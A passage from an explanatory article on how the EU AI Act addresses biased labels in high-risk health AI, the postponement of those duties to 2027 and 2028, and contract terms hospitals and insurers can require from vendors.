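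The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the comparison. Developers of high-risk systems will have to state what they assume their data measure. A developer who uses cost as a label for need, for example, would have to state that assumption. Developers will also have to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define a method for this, so a developer might check whether each group is well represented without checking whether the label measures what it should. High-risk systems include emergency triage software and many AI medical devices, but a hospital's scheduling tool may well fall outside the definition.

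These duties don't apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Until then, buyers have the most influence through the contract. A hospital or insurer can refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor discloses the exact label, lets the buyer run the tool silently on local patients, hands over the scores for outside checks, and lets the buyer switch the tool off without penalty.
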